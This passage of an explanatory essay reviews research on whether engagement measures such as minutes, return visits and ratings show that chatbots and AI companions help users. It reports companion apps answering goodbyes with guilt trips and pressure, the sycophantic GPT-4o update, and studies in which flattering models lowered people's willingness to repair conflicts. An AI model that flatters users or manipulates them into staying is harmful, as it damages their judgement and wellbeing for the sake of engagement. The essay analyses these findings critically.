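| Measure over four weeks | Median user | Remaining variation explained, across the four outcomes | Significant? |
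|---|---|---|---|
| Days active | 19 | 0.64–1.15% | For all four |
| Sessions | 36 | 0.76–1.00% | For all four |
| Total minutes | 2,341 | 0.58–0.92% | For all four |
| Messages sent | 510 | 0.14–0.27% | For none |

Van Swearingen and colleagues conclude that encouraging people to return regularly may help them more than encouraging long conversations. This is plausible and fits the idea of effective engagement, since practising a skill regularly usually works better than discussing it once at length. But the relationships are very weak. Ten extra days of use were associated with life satisfaction only about 0.27 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale.

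The contrast between regular use and long conversations is also less clear than it looks. Total minutes predicted every outcome, and users can accumulate minutes by opening the app often or by having long conversations. Dividing the medians gives roughly 65 minutes and 14 messages per session, or more than four minutes per message. The researchers limited each session to 120 minutes to reduce idle time, but the app may still have been open and unused for some of each session. If so, total minutes partly measure how often people opened the app. The estimates for messages were also positive, and a significant result for days but not for messages doesn't establish that the two differ.

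The lack of a control group is more serious. People often look for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later without it. The study therefore can't show that Ash caused any of the improvement. It also can't show that regular use was better than occasional use, since someone whose life is becoming more orderly may find it easier both to sleep and to open an app every day. Finally, the study included only people who completed the survey after four weeks, so it missed anyone who had recovered or got worse and then left.

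The Therabot trial shows how much a control group can matter. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Half, chosen at random, could use the Therabot chatbot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Depression scores fell an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Without the waiting-list group, the researchers might have attributed the whole 6.1-point drop to the chatbot instead of 3.5 points of it.

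A difference of 3.5 points is still a large effect, and it is better evidence that a chatbot can treat mental illness than there is for Ash. It may overstate what Therabot adds to other kinds of help, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which might not happen with an ordinary app.

Participants used Therabot for a little over six hours on average, while the median Ash user recorded about 39 hours over the same number of weeks. The two studies recruited different people and may have measured time differently, but the comparison suggests that a chatbot can help someone a lot without taking up much of their time.

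### When relief brings people back

Some people ask the same health question again and again because no answer reassures them for long. Someone with health anxiety may ask whether a headache could be a brain tumour, feel better when the answer is no, then wonder an hour later whether they described the pain correctly. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), asking for reassurance can be a compulsion, like repeatedly checking that a door is locked.

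Research on patients supports the first part of this pattern, the quick relief. In *An experimental analysis of hypochondriasis*, Abramowitz and Moore (2007) exposed 27 people with severe health anxiety to things that triggered their fears. Those then allowed to do what usually made them feel safe, such as checking their bodies or seeking reassurance, became less anxious immediately. Those who had to refrain also became less anxious, but more gradually. People who always seek reassurance therefore get relief sooner, but have little chance to learn that the fear would have faded by itself.

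The relief that reassurance brings may not last. Lucock and colleagues (1997), in *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, followed 60 patients whose stomach examinations had found nothing serious. Most felt reassured at first. Patients with low health anxiety stayed reassured, but among those with high health anxiety, worry had returned within a day and was still elevated a year later. A survey taken as patients left the clinic would have suggested that reassurance worked for most of them.

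There is also some experimental evidence that such habits cause anxiety as well as relieving it. Olatunji and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of safety behaviors on health anxiety*, asked 30 people to do many of the things that anxious people do to protect their health for a week, while 30 others only recorded their normal behaviour. The first group became more anxious about their health. The experiment combined many habits, so it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for reassurance.

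If chatbots have the same effect, return visits would be a misleading measure for these users. The habit of asking could grow stronger even if every answer was accurate, polite and brief and every visit left the user satisfied. User ratings would probably miss the problem too, especially if users also give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Chatbots could make the habit worse than a doctor or a relative would, because they are available at any hour and can answer the same question any number of times.

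But no trial seems to have tested whether repeated reassurance from a chatbot maintains health anxiety or OCD. The trials described above can't settle this, because Tan and colleagues excluded people with known mental health disorders and Luettgau and colleagues gave each person a single conversation. The claim that chatbots worsen these conditions is therefore an inference from how reassurance works between people, though a fairly strong one. It also concerns a narrower problem than emotional dependence on an AI companion, because someone can depend on reassurance without feeling attached to whoever provides it.

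Usage data might help identify these users if it recorded what people asked as well as how often. Someone managing diabetes could ask 20 different questions in a month, while someone else asks the same question 20 times. Repetition was a sign of trouble in Bing searches too, but it isn't enough on its own, because a person who asks about chest pain for the fifth time may have a new symptom.

Therapists who treat OCD often use exposure and response prevention, in which patients face a feared situation without performing their usual compulsion. An assistant could do something similar by answering a health question once, checking for new symptoms if the person asks again, and otherwise helping them tolerate the doubt. A fair trial would compare this approach with an assistant that answers every time, and measure anxiety and missed illnesses several months later. The assistant that answers every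 time would probably get more visits and better ratings in the first week, even if it helped people less.

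## Does time with an AI companion relieve loneliness?

Spending time together is part of friendship, so minutes of use should be a better measure of benefit for a companion (an AI system that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional company) than for a source of health advice. But those minutes may replace time with other people, and the company that runs the companion can prolong conversations that users wanted to end.

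Return visits are also an ambiguous sign of benefit. A lonely person who makes two friends at a climbing club and deletes the app counts as a lost user, as does a smoker who quits and no longer needs an app.

Many people also use general-purpose assistants for company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

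### Fifteen minutes of company

The best evidence that companions help comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot called Jessie, talking to another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. People rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after:

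| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a conversation with a stranger. The fall in loneliness after YouTube could have been due to chance. The groups were small because the researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing a comprehension question, but the results held when they included them.

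The relief seems to depend on how the chatbot behaves. In a later experiment with 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after 15 minutes with a warm companion, but by 2.1 points with an assistant told to be formal and unemotional. Loneliness didn't fall with a chatbot that could only help with grammar, units and arithmetic. The companion's advantage came mainly from making people feel heard, and less from its skill at conversation.

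De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long version, in which 314 people talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by about six points in an average session. If that relief had lasted, seven sessions would have lowered loneliness by about 41 points, more than the average person's starting level. Loneliness declined only gradually over the week, and it also declined in the control group, so most of the relief from each session must have worn off by the next day. Temporary relief can still be worth having, as with a painkiller, but people could keep coming back for it without becoming less lonely over time.

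In this experiment, engagement tracked relief to some extent. Every ten extra messages people sent went with about 0.8 points more relief, while writing longer messages made no clear difference. The link with message count was only just statistically significant and came from an exploratory analysis. The experiment also didn't randomise the number of messages, so people may have written more because the conversation was already going well.

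Texting another person may relieve loneliness more over time than texting a chatbot. In a 2026 experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues, people texted either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer every day. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that texting the peer reduced loneliness over time, and did so more than texting the chatbot. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), people in the human group had met briefly face to face beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The comparison may therefore somewhat favor the human peer. But a new acquaintance can also introduce someone to other people, which a chatbot can't do.

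### Three or four weeks of company

Longer trials have mostly found little lasting effect in either direction. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control activity for 21 days and found no significant effect on their social lives. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

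*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app for students. Loneliness fell more, and sense of belonging rose more, among students who had the app than among those who didn't, but both effects were tiny (standardised coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04). The analysis included students who hardly used the app, so the effect on regular users may have been larger. Flourish also aims to improve students' wellbeing rather than to be their friend, so the results may not apply to AI companions.

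The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week study of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, working with OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

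None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. However, people who used the chatbot more did worse on them, whichever condition they were in. The researchers randomised the type of conversation but let participants choose how much to use the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. For example, someone going through a bad month may both see friends less and talk to ChatGPT more.

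The same problem affects some of the more detailed findings that the two organisations first publicised. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with MIT, links brief use of voice to better wellbeing and prolonged daily use of it to worse outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions, but people chose how long to talk, so these comparisons are not randomised. OpenAI warns that the link between longer daily use and worse outcomes is not causal.

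All of the participants used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it. Another experiment paid some ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks and found that they were slightly less lonely than those who kept using it, but most of the people in that experiment used it mainly for work.

In an accompanying study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in over 3 million conversations. They also analysed 4,076 survey responses from users of ChatGPT's voice mode. The respondents included ordinary users and people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

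Most conversations, even among heavy users, showed no sign of emotional engagement. A small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional engagement, and very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence. An average across all users would therefore reveal little about the people for whom companionship matters most. If ten more minutes per day meant faster work for most users but growing isolation for 1% of them, the company would see only the rise in minutes.

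### Wanting more, liking it less

People sometimes want something more strongly while enjoying it less, as some gamblers do. Psychologists call these two responses "wanting" and "liking". A user's return visits depend at least partly on wanting, so they could be a misleading measure of enjoyment if the two responses diverged.

Kirk and colleagues tested this with 2,028 British adults, who each talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They had identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that made it more relationship-seeking, and they added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts. The most relationship-seeking version was warm, expressed emotions and claimed to have experiences of its own, while the least was cold and formal. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, and to conversations about either personal matters or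 British politics.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Points are on a 100-point scale.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
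| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (range −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks, including loneliness | +0.04 SD (range −0.02 to 0.10) |

The relationship-seeking versions lost most of their initial appeal over the month, but people still felt sadder when conversations with them ended and were more inclined to seek AI company again. People felt slightly better right after talking to these versions, though this advantage also shrank. The ranges in the last two rows are narrow, so a large benefit or harm to the average participant is unlikely.

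Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest for a moderately relationship-seeking model. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is the original model's behaviour and 1 is the warmest version, they peaked at 0.5. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so a company that followed its users' preferences might make its assistant warmer, but would have reason to stop well short of the warmest version.

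The evidence that liking and wanting diverged is less dramatic than it first appears. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 0.17 points less engaging with each session, a drop of about three points over the month. Roughly half of the narrowing in the table came from people coming to like the colder versions more. People also grew sadder when conversations ended, whichever version they used, mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access.

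Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of individual participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Some of them may be in this group only because their ratings varied by chance, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking version and personal conversations, which is closer to how people use a companion, it was one more for every 11.

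Talking about personal matters did not improve people's emotional health either. After four weeks, the emotional health of people who had discussed personal matters with the AI was 0.06 SD worse than that of people who had discussed politics. It was about the same as that of people who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group's was somewhat better. This suggests a missed benefit more than a direct harm, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

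The experiment provides limited evidence about engagement measures because the researchers set how often people talked to the AI. They didn't observe whether people who wanted to talk to it more would have done so. If people acted on their stated intentions, a company that tested these versions for retention would choose a relationship-seeking one, even though it did not make users healthier or less lonely.

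### Attachment and addiction

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that these bonds can be meaningful, but found too little evidence to call them either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

In psychology, someone who is attached to another person wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, gets from them the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Liking a chatbot or using it frequently is not enough to meet this definition. Problematic use involves losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm, so using a chatbot for reassurance is not necessarily problematic.

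Kirk and colleagues' results seem compatible with this. The team measured two parts of attachment, sadness at separation and a wish to discuss problems with the AI, but their participants did not show the harm to health or livelihood that marks a severe addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the word "addiction" more readily. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, they distinguish escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes".

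The review is not conclusive, because it covers only a selection of studies and its authors had lost the detailed records of their original search. The lack of evidence for addiction in 12 studies is a reason not to assume that every devoted user is being harmed, though it doesn't show that no users are addicted. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the related point that the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or that the AI has become central to how a person copes with distress.

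### Do companions make people lonely, or do lonely people use them?

Most of the evidence that AI companions cause lasting harm is correlational, and loneliness is an obvious reason to use one. Suppose lonely people score 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale and everyone else scores 30. Only the lonely people use a companion, and it lowers their score to 55. Users are then 25 points lonelier than non-users, even though the companion made each of them less lonely.

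This makes surveys hard to interpret, including one by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Heavier use was associated with higher wellbeing overall, according to Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026). But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, it was associated with lower wellbeing, especially if they used the service mainly for companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with their chatbots also had lower wellbeing.

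All of these findings are correlations, including the favourable one. The university's summary goes beyond correlation when it says that users with limited social networks "felt more lonely after" seeking support. The survey can't establish that, because people who are already in distress have more to confide and may have nobody else to tell. It does suggest that an extra hour means different things for different users. A company could find that heavy users were happier on average and miss the opposite pattern among the most isolated.

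People's stated reasons for using Character.AI were also an unreliable guide to how they used it. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason, but just over half described their chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the 244 people who shared their transcripts, more than 80% of conversations involved seeking emotional or social support. A company that relied on a sign-up questionnaire to identify people seeking companionship would therefore miss most of them.

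Following people over time helps to establish whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but the effect of chatbot use on connection was not significant.

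Both directions are therefore plausible, and the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is at least as strong as the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* notes that the study was exploratory. Even when the order of events is known, something else could have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness. After a breakup, for example, someone might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel loneliest in June, when friends have stopped checking on them.

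A meta-analysis of 21 papers, cited in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This could happen because AI replaces friends or because people turn to AI after losing friends.

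Random assignment rules out reverse causation, but only for whatever the researchers assigned:

| Study | What the researchers assigned at random | Length | Result | Could loneliness explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | A daily chat with a companion, or only a survey | 7 days | Less loneliness just after chatting | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | A companion or a control activity | 21 days | No significant effect | No |
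| Fang and colleagues, assigned conditions | Voice or text, and type of conversation | 4 weeks | No significant effect | No |
| Fang and colleagues, amount of use | Nothing | 4 weeks | Heavier users did worse | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | How relationship-seeking the AI was | 4 weeks | More wanting, no lasting benefit | No |
| Yutong Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | One survey | Isolated heavy users had lower wellbeing | Yes |
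| Folk and Dunn | Nothing | 12 months | Depends on the measure of loneliness | Partly |

The studies that rule out reverse causation find short-term relief and little lasting change. The worrying results come from studies that don't rule it out. The first group still doesn't establish that companions are harmless, because De Freitas and colleagues assigned people 15 minutes a day, and Kirk and colleagues ten minutes at most, mostly to adults who had not sought out a companion. The main concern is about isolated people who choose to spend hours a day with one, for months or years. A deactivation experiment among those users would be much more informative, though researchers would have to avoid cutting off someone's only source of support.

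### When the user says goodbye

A user who says "I think I'll log off now" has clearly signalled that they want to stop, whether or not the companion relieves their loneliness. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps respond to such messages. The researchers had a GPT model play a user on each app, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and checked them for emotional manipulation.

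The researchers identified six tactics in chatbots' replies to users who said goodbye. Some replies implied that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user to answer a question, and others carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The researchers then tested such replies on people in controlled chats and found that the replies could increase activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the extra activity better than enjoyment did.

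The multiple is large partly because people normally do very little after saying goodbye, so the time involved may be short. But the finding is stronger evidence against using minutes and messages to measure benefit than any correlation with loneliness, because it concerns a design change and the reason people stayed. An angry reply to a chatbot that tries to keep someone from leaving adds as much to the message count as a happy one, so an A/B test that judged farewells by messages sent would favour the manipulative version.

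The same tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that judged them by retention might reject them. But return visits can also increase without benefiting the user. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots that seem to need the user to check on them every day, and apps that unlock new abilities for people who visit more often. Someone who opens the app out of guilt about leaving their companion alone still counts as a returning user.

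## What are assistants optimised for now?

When a companion app answers a goodbye with a guilt trip, the cause could be the model's training, the company's instructions to the model, or an A/B test that happened to favour clingy replies. General-purpose assistants are also trained, instructed and tested, and a company can optimise for engagement at any of these stages. For example, a company that never trains a model on time spent may still use time spent to choose between models.

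### Where an objective enters

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal also matters, so adding a new one can weaken the influence of the rest.

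Some of the scores typically come from a preference model, which learns from people's choices to predict which responses they will prefer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that training now often includes examples generated from written statements of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A company's stated aims can therefore affect training directly.

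Training produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points. The company has to choose which checkpoints to test on users and which system prompt to use. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The last step is usually an A/B test.

| Stage | What the company chooses | A documented example |
|---|---|---|
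| Training | Which kinds of response become more likely | OpenAI added a reward for thumbs-up ratings |
| Choosing a version | Which checkpoints to test on users | Meta ranks them by predicted engagement |
| Instructions | Which system prompt to use | Meta ranks these by predicted engagement too |
| Launch | Which version everybody gets | OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage |

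Choosing the best of 20 system prompts by return visits optimises for return visits, even if nobody has ever trained the model on them.

### Who will be back within six hours?

Meta has published a detailed account of how it uses engagement to choose between versions. An A/B test there takes seven days to show an effect on engagement, and the company can test only a few of the versions its teams produce. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe a tool that predicts the result before any user has seen the new version. It works in four steps:

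1. A classifier learns from past conversations to predict whether a user will start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. It sees the conversation so far and the assistant's response.
2. The new version and the version it would replace both respond to the same 4,832 cases, which come from real conversations. The classifier scores every response.
3. A formula turns the difference between the two average scores into a predicted effect on engagement. Meta's researchers fitted the formula to past A/B tests. It also uses three other features, one of which is whether the new model belongs to a higher, lower or equal tier of capability.
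4. The tool repeats the calculation on random resamples of the cases. If the results don't consistently point the same way, it makes no prediction.

The researchers then froze the formula and compared its predictions with 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests. Engagement had clearly risen or fallen in 68 of the comparisons. The tool made 75 predictions, and 58 were right. This gives two measures of accuracy, precision (how many of its predictions were right) and recall (how many of the real changes it found):

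Precision = 58/75 = 77.3%

Recall = 58/68 = 85.3%

F1 = 2 × 58/(75 + 68) = 81.1%

F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. A tool that made one prediction and got it right would have perfect precision but an F1 of only 2.9%, because it would have missed the other 67 changes. The 17 predictions that Meta's tool got wrong were all about versions with no clear effect on engagement. It never predicted a rise when engagement clearly fell, or a fall when engagement clearly rose.

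However, the result depends heavily on what the tool was comparing:

| Models compared | Comparisons | F1, classifier alone | Wrong direction, classifier alone | F1, full tool | Wrong direction, full tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 31 | 97.1% | 0 |
| Same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 0 | 66.7% | 0 |
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 31 | 81.1% | 0 |

When the models came from different tiers, the classifier alone got the direction wrong almost every time, and the tool corrected these errors mainly by using the tier. But Meta uses the tool to choose between checkpoints and between system prompts, usually within the same tier. The relevant F1 is therefore closer to 67%, and the tool's small improvement over the classifier alone could be due to chance. Many of the comparisons also shared a control group, so they provide less evidence than 113 separate tests would.

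Even a perfect score would show only that the tool predicts engagement. "The optimization target is not user welfare", Li and colleagues write, noting that a user may return within six hours because the assistant helped or because it didn't. For example, a user may come back to ask about dessert after a recipe worked, or to complain that their code still crashes. Someone with health anxiety who asks about the same headache again at bedtime counts as a success, but someone who gets everything they need and returns the following week counts as not returning. Six-hour returns are probably a worse sign of benefit than the monthly retention that OpenAI tracks, because a new need has so little time to arise.

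Li and colleagues say that the tool should only help decide which versions get an A/B test, and that launch decisions still depend on randomised experiments and human review. This is an important safeguard, but it doesn't cover versions that are never tested, and the researchers acknowledge that the tool could discard one that would have helped users. The tool also lets a company compare many more versions than it could test on people, which strengthens selection for engagement and makes Goodhart's law more of a concern.

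The tool has advantages for users too. It could stop a faulty version from reaching them, since a badly broken assistant presumably drives people away. The company can also still measure benefit to users in the A/B tests that follow.

### What companies say they aim for

In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It argues that people who get real help will choose to keep subscribing.

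That argument is plausible for everyday tasks, because people can often tell whether an assistant finished the job. It is weaker where people can't judge the answers, or where they pay to keep a companion they would feel guilty about leaving. It also depends on how the company makes money. An extra hour of use brings in no more revenue from a flat subscription, but it usually does from advertising.

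The Model Spec, OpenAI's public framework for how its models should behave, includes a section called "No other objectives". According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), this section commits the company to optimising responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier "non-beneficial" is sensible, since a student may gain a great deal from an extra half hour. But to keep the commitment, OpenAI must be able to distinguish beneficial from non-beneficial time, and it can't do that by measuring minutes alone.

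OpenAI describes its Model Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. It accepts that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. The Spec covers the model, not the whole product, so it's unclear whether a commitment about responses would restrict features such as notifications that bring people back.

Outsiders can check some of these aims by testing how a model behaves, for example by counting how often it flatters people or tries to stop them from leaving. OpenAI has released its own tests, which try to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. It reports that its models have followed the Spec more closely over time.

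Checking why a model behaves as it does is much harder. A test can show that an assistant flatters its users, but not whether the company rewarded flattery, failed to notice it, or chose that version because people came back more often. Outsiders normally can't see the reward weights, the rejected versions or the figures used to decide on a launch. They mostly rely on what companies choose to publish, as Meta did with its tool and OpenAI did after a launch went wrong.

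### The update that people liked in testing

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

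The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI says the ratings signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it isn't certain how much the ratings contributed.

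OpenAI's automated tests found no problems with the new model, but none of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on the strength of the favourable results, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error because it relied partly on the kind of feedback that had helped cause it. If people rate flattery more highly, both training and testing on ratings will favour a flattering model. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model on something other than ratings.

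OpenAI also used feedback, among other evidence, to monitor the update over the following weekend, and concluded that it had failed. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night to reduce the problem quickly, then restored the earlier model, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

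### Better ratings for worse advice

This problem was not limited to one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, from several companies on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. In all the posts chosen, other users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, but the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. Newer models may do this less, but the paper's experiments on how people respond to flattery should stay relevant for longer.

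In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that affirmed what they had done or one that disapproved of it. The table shows how the answers of people with the affirming model differed, on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
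| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Rating of the responses' quality | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +0.61 |

A company that judged the two models by ratings or by people's intention to return would choose the one that made people less willing to apologise. Return visits may therefore be no better than ratings at revealing this problem, although the researchers did not observe whether people came back.

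Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined conflicts, and the effects on people's judgement were larger. In one, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies, and a warm, human style made no significant difference to those effects. In the other, they told some people that a human had written the reply. Those people rated the reply more highly, but flattery changed their judgement about as much as it changed other people's. Users often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that many didn't recognise the flattery.

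The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the harm done by flattery from the benefit of criticism. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, and some people may have been right not to apologise. The main results also cover only what people intended to do after one conversation. But in an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation, which suggests that the effect extends beyond answers on a scale.

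### When users notice the harm

Anthropic has looked for a similar pattern in real use. Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three risks: that users would come to believe something false, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or hand over personal decisions or actions. For example, some users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and seemed to send them unchanged. Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

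The researchers then studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. However, the ratings were quite different when there were signs that harm had already happened:

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-ups compared with the average |
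|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had made a moral judgement that wasn't truly their own | Much lower |

This is probably because people in the last two groups often expressed regret. Some had sent messages the AI drafted and then felt the words weren't theirs. People who had adopted a false belief usually had no reason to complain, because they still thought it was true. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm that users notice, but not the harm of being misled. The same applies to the people who trusted a wrong AI summary of medical evidence, since they were about as confident as everyone else.

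These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. People in distress may give a thumbs-up because they felt heard, regardless of the advice. The ratings apply to whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give them, and depend on classifiers that make mistakes. But the pattern was consistent across subjects such as relationships and health, so it doesn't just reflect which topics people rate highly.

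The errors in ratings don't necessarily carry over to a trained model. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 test conversations likely to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking from more responses selects more strongly for whatever the preference model rewards.

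More pressure did not much change how common the troubling responses were. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, because a model that simply copied users' approval might have favoured such responses. But this preference model would not have corrected the behaviour either. The test used artificial conversations designed to be difficult, and another Claude model judged the results somewhat inconsistently, so any true effect may be smaller than the measured one.

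### Ratings and minutes go wrong in different ways

A rating is a proxy too, but its errors differ from those of time spent. The table compares the two measures in some typical cases. The entries for ratings are partly inferences from the evidence on search, learning, health and advice.

| What happens | Time spent | Likely rating | User benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers correctly at once | Low | Good | High |
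| The assistant keeps failing at a task | High | Bad | Low |
| The assistant gives a clear but wrong answer | Low | Good, unless the user finds out | Negative |
| The assistant flatters someone about a quarrel | High or low | Good | Probably negative |
| A tutor makes a pupil work for the answer | Fairly high | Good or bad | High |

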